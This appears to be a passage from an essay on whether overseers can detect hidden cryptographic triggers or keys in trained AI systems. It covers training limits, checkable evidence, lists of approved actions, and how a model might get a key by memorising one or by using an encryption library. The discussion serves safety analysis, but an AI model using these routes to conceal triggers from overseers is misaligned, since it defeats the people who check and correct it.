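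One reason for doubt is that the hard systems contain secrets that somebody drew at random. Impagliazzo and Levin repeat an observation that generating problems that are hard for someone else is different from generating ones that are hard for oneself. The owner of a pseudorandom function picks the key first and never has to search for it. Training has to search for weights that fit the examples, which is much the same problem the overseer faces. Because training is an efficient algorithm, it cannot acquire a pseudorandom function from examples alone, and ordinary gradient descent has trouble even with parities. Any rules a model has learned from its data are therefore rules that at least one efficient learner could find.

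This should reassure the overseer only slightly, because the learner that found these rules may have used 10^25 operations, and the overseer may be able to run far fewer. Repeating the training would produce a second model that could be just as hard to understand and could behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

An overseer who controls the training can also choose the data, record the random seeds, save intermediate versions of the model, and restrict the model to kinds of rules that are easier to check. Christiano and colleagues think that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect a trigger hidden in the finished code. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of concealment in their impossibility theorem, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense.

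Overseers can also ask for evidence that is easy to check. Finding a 1,000-bit key may be infeasible, but testing a supplied key is quick. If the key gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, testing it on 460 fresh random examples has about a 99% chance of exposing an error. An overseer could refuse to let a system act until it has supplied evidence of this kind.

An overseer may not need to predict everything a system does. Suppose a system uses a pseudorandom function to pick one of 1,000 approved actions. Nobody without the key can predict which action it will take, but anyone can confirm that the action is on the list. The theorems show that some properties of some systems are hard to predict, but the property that matters for safety may not be one of them.

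Each of these arguments has a good reply. The claim that training cannot find cryptographic functions matters less if a model can get a key another way. Random strings are common in ordinary data, such as the configuration files with randomly generated access keys that Finzi and colleagues mention. A model that memorised one such string would have a key without having learned any difficult rule. A model that can run programs could also use a standard encryption library, and we could then infer little about what the whole system can compute from the limits of gradient training.

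How much this matters depends on what the overseer can see. If a 128-bit key appeared as an unbroken string in a log of 10^12 bits, the overseer could try every starting position, which would take about 12 days at a million trials per second. If the model stored the key in its weights in some unknown form, the overseer would have no such list of candidates to try. An overseer who records every random choice and every use of an outside program therefore has a much easier task than one who sees only the final answers.

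A single harmful input proves that a system can misbehave, but nobody knows how to give a short, easily checked proof that an arbitrary system has no such input. The test with 460 examples gives no information about very rare inputs, or about situations the overseer did not sample from.

The list of approved actions works because the overseer can recognise a safe action by looking at it. The safety of many actions, such as running a long program the system has written, depends on consequences the overseer may be unable to work out in time. Allowing only actions that are easy to check would avoid this problem, but would also rule out some of the work people want such systems to do.
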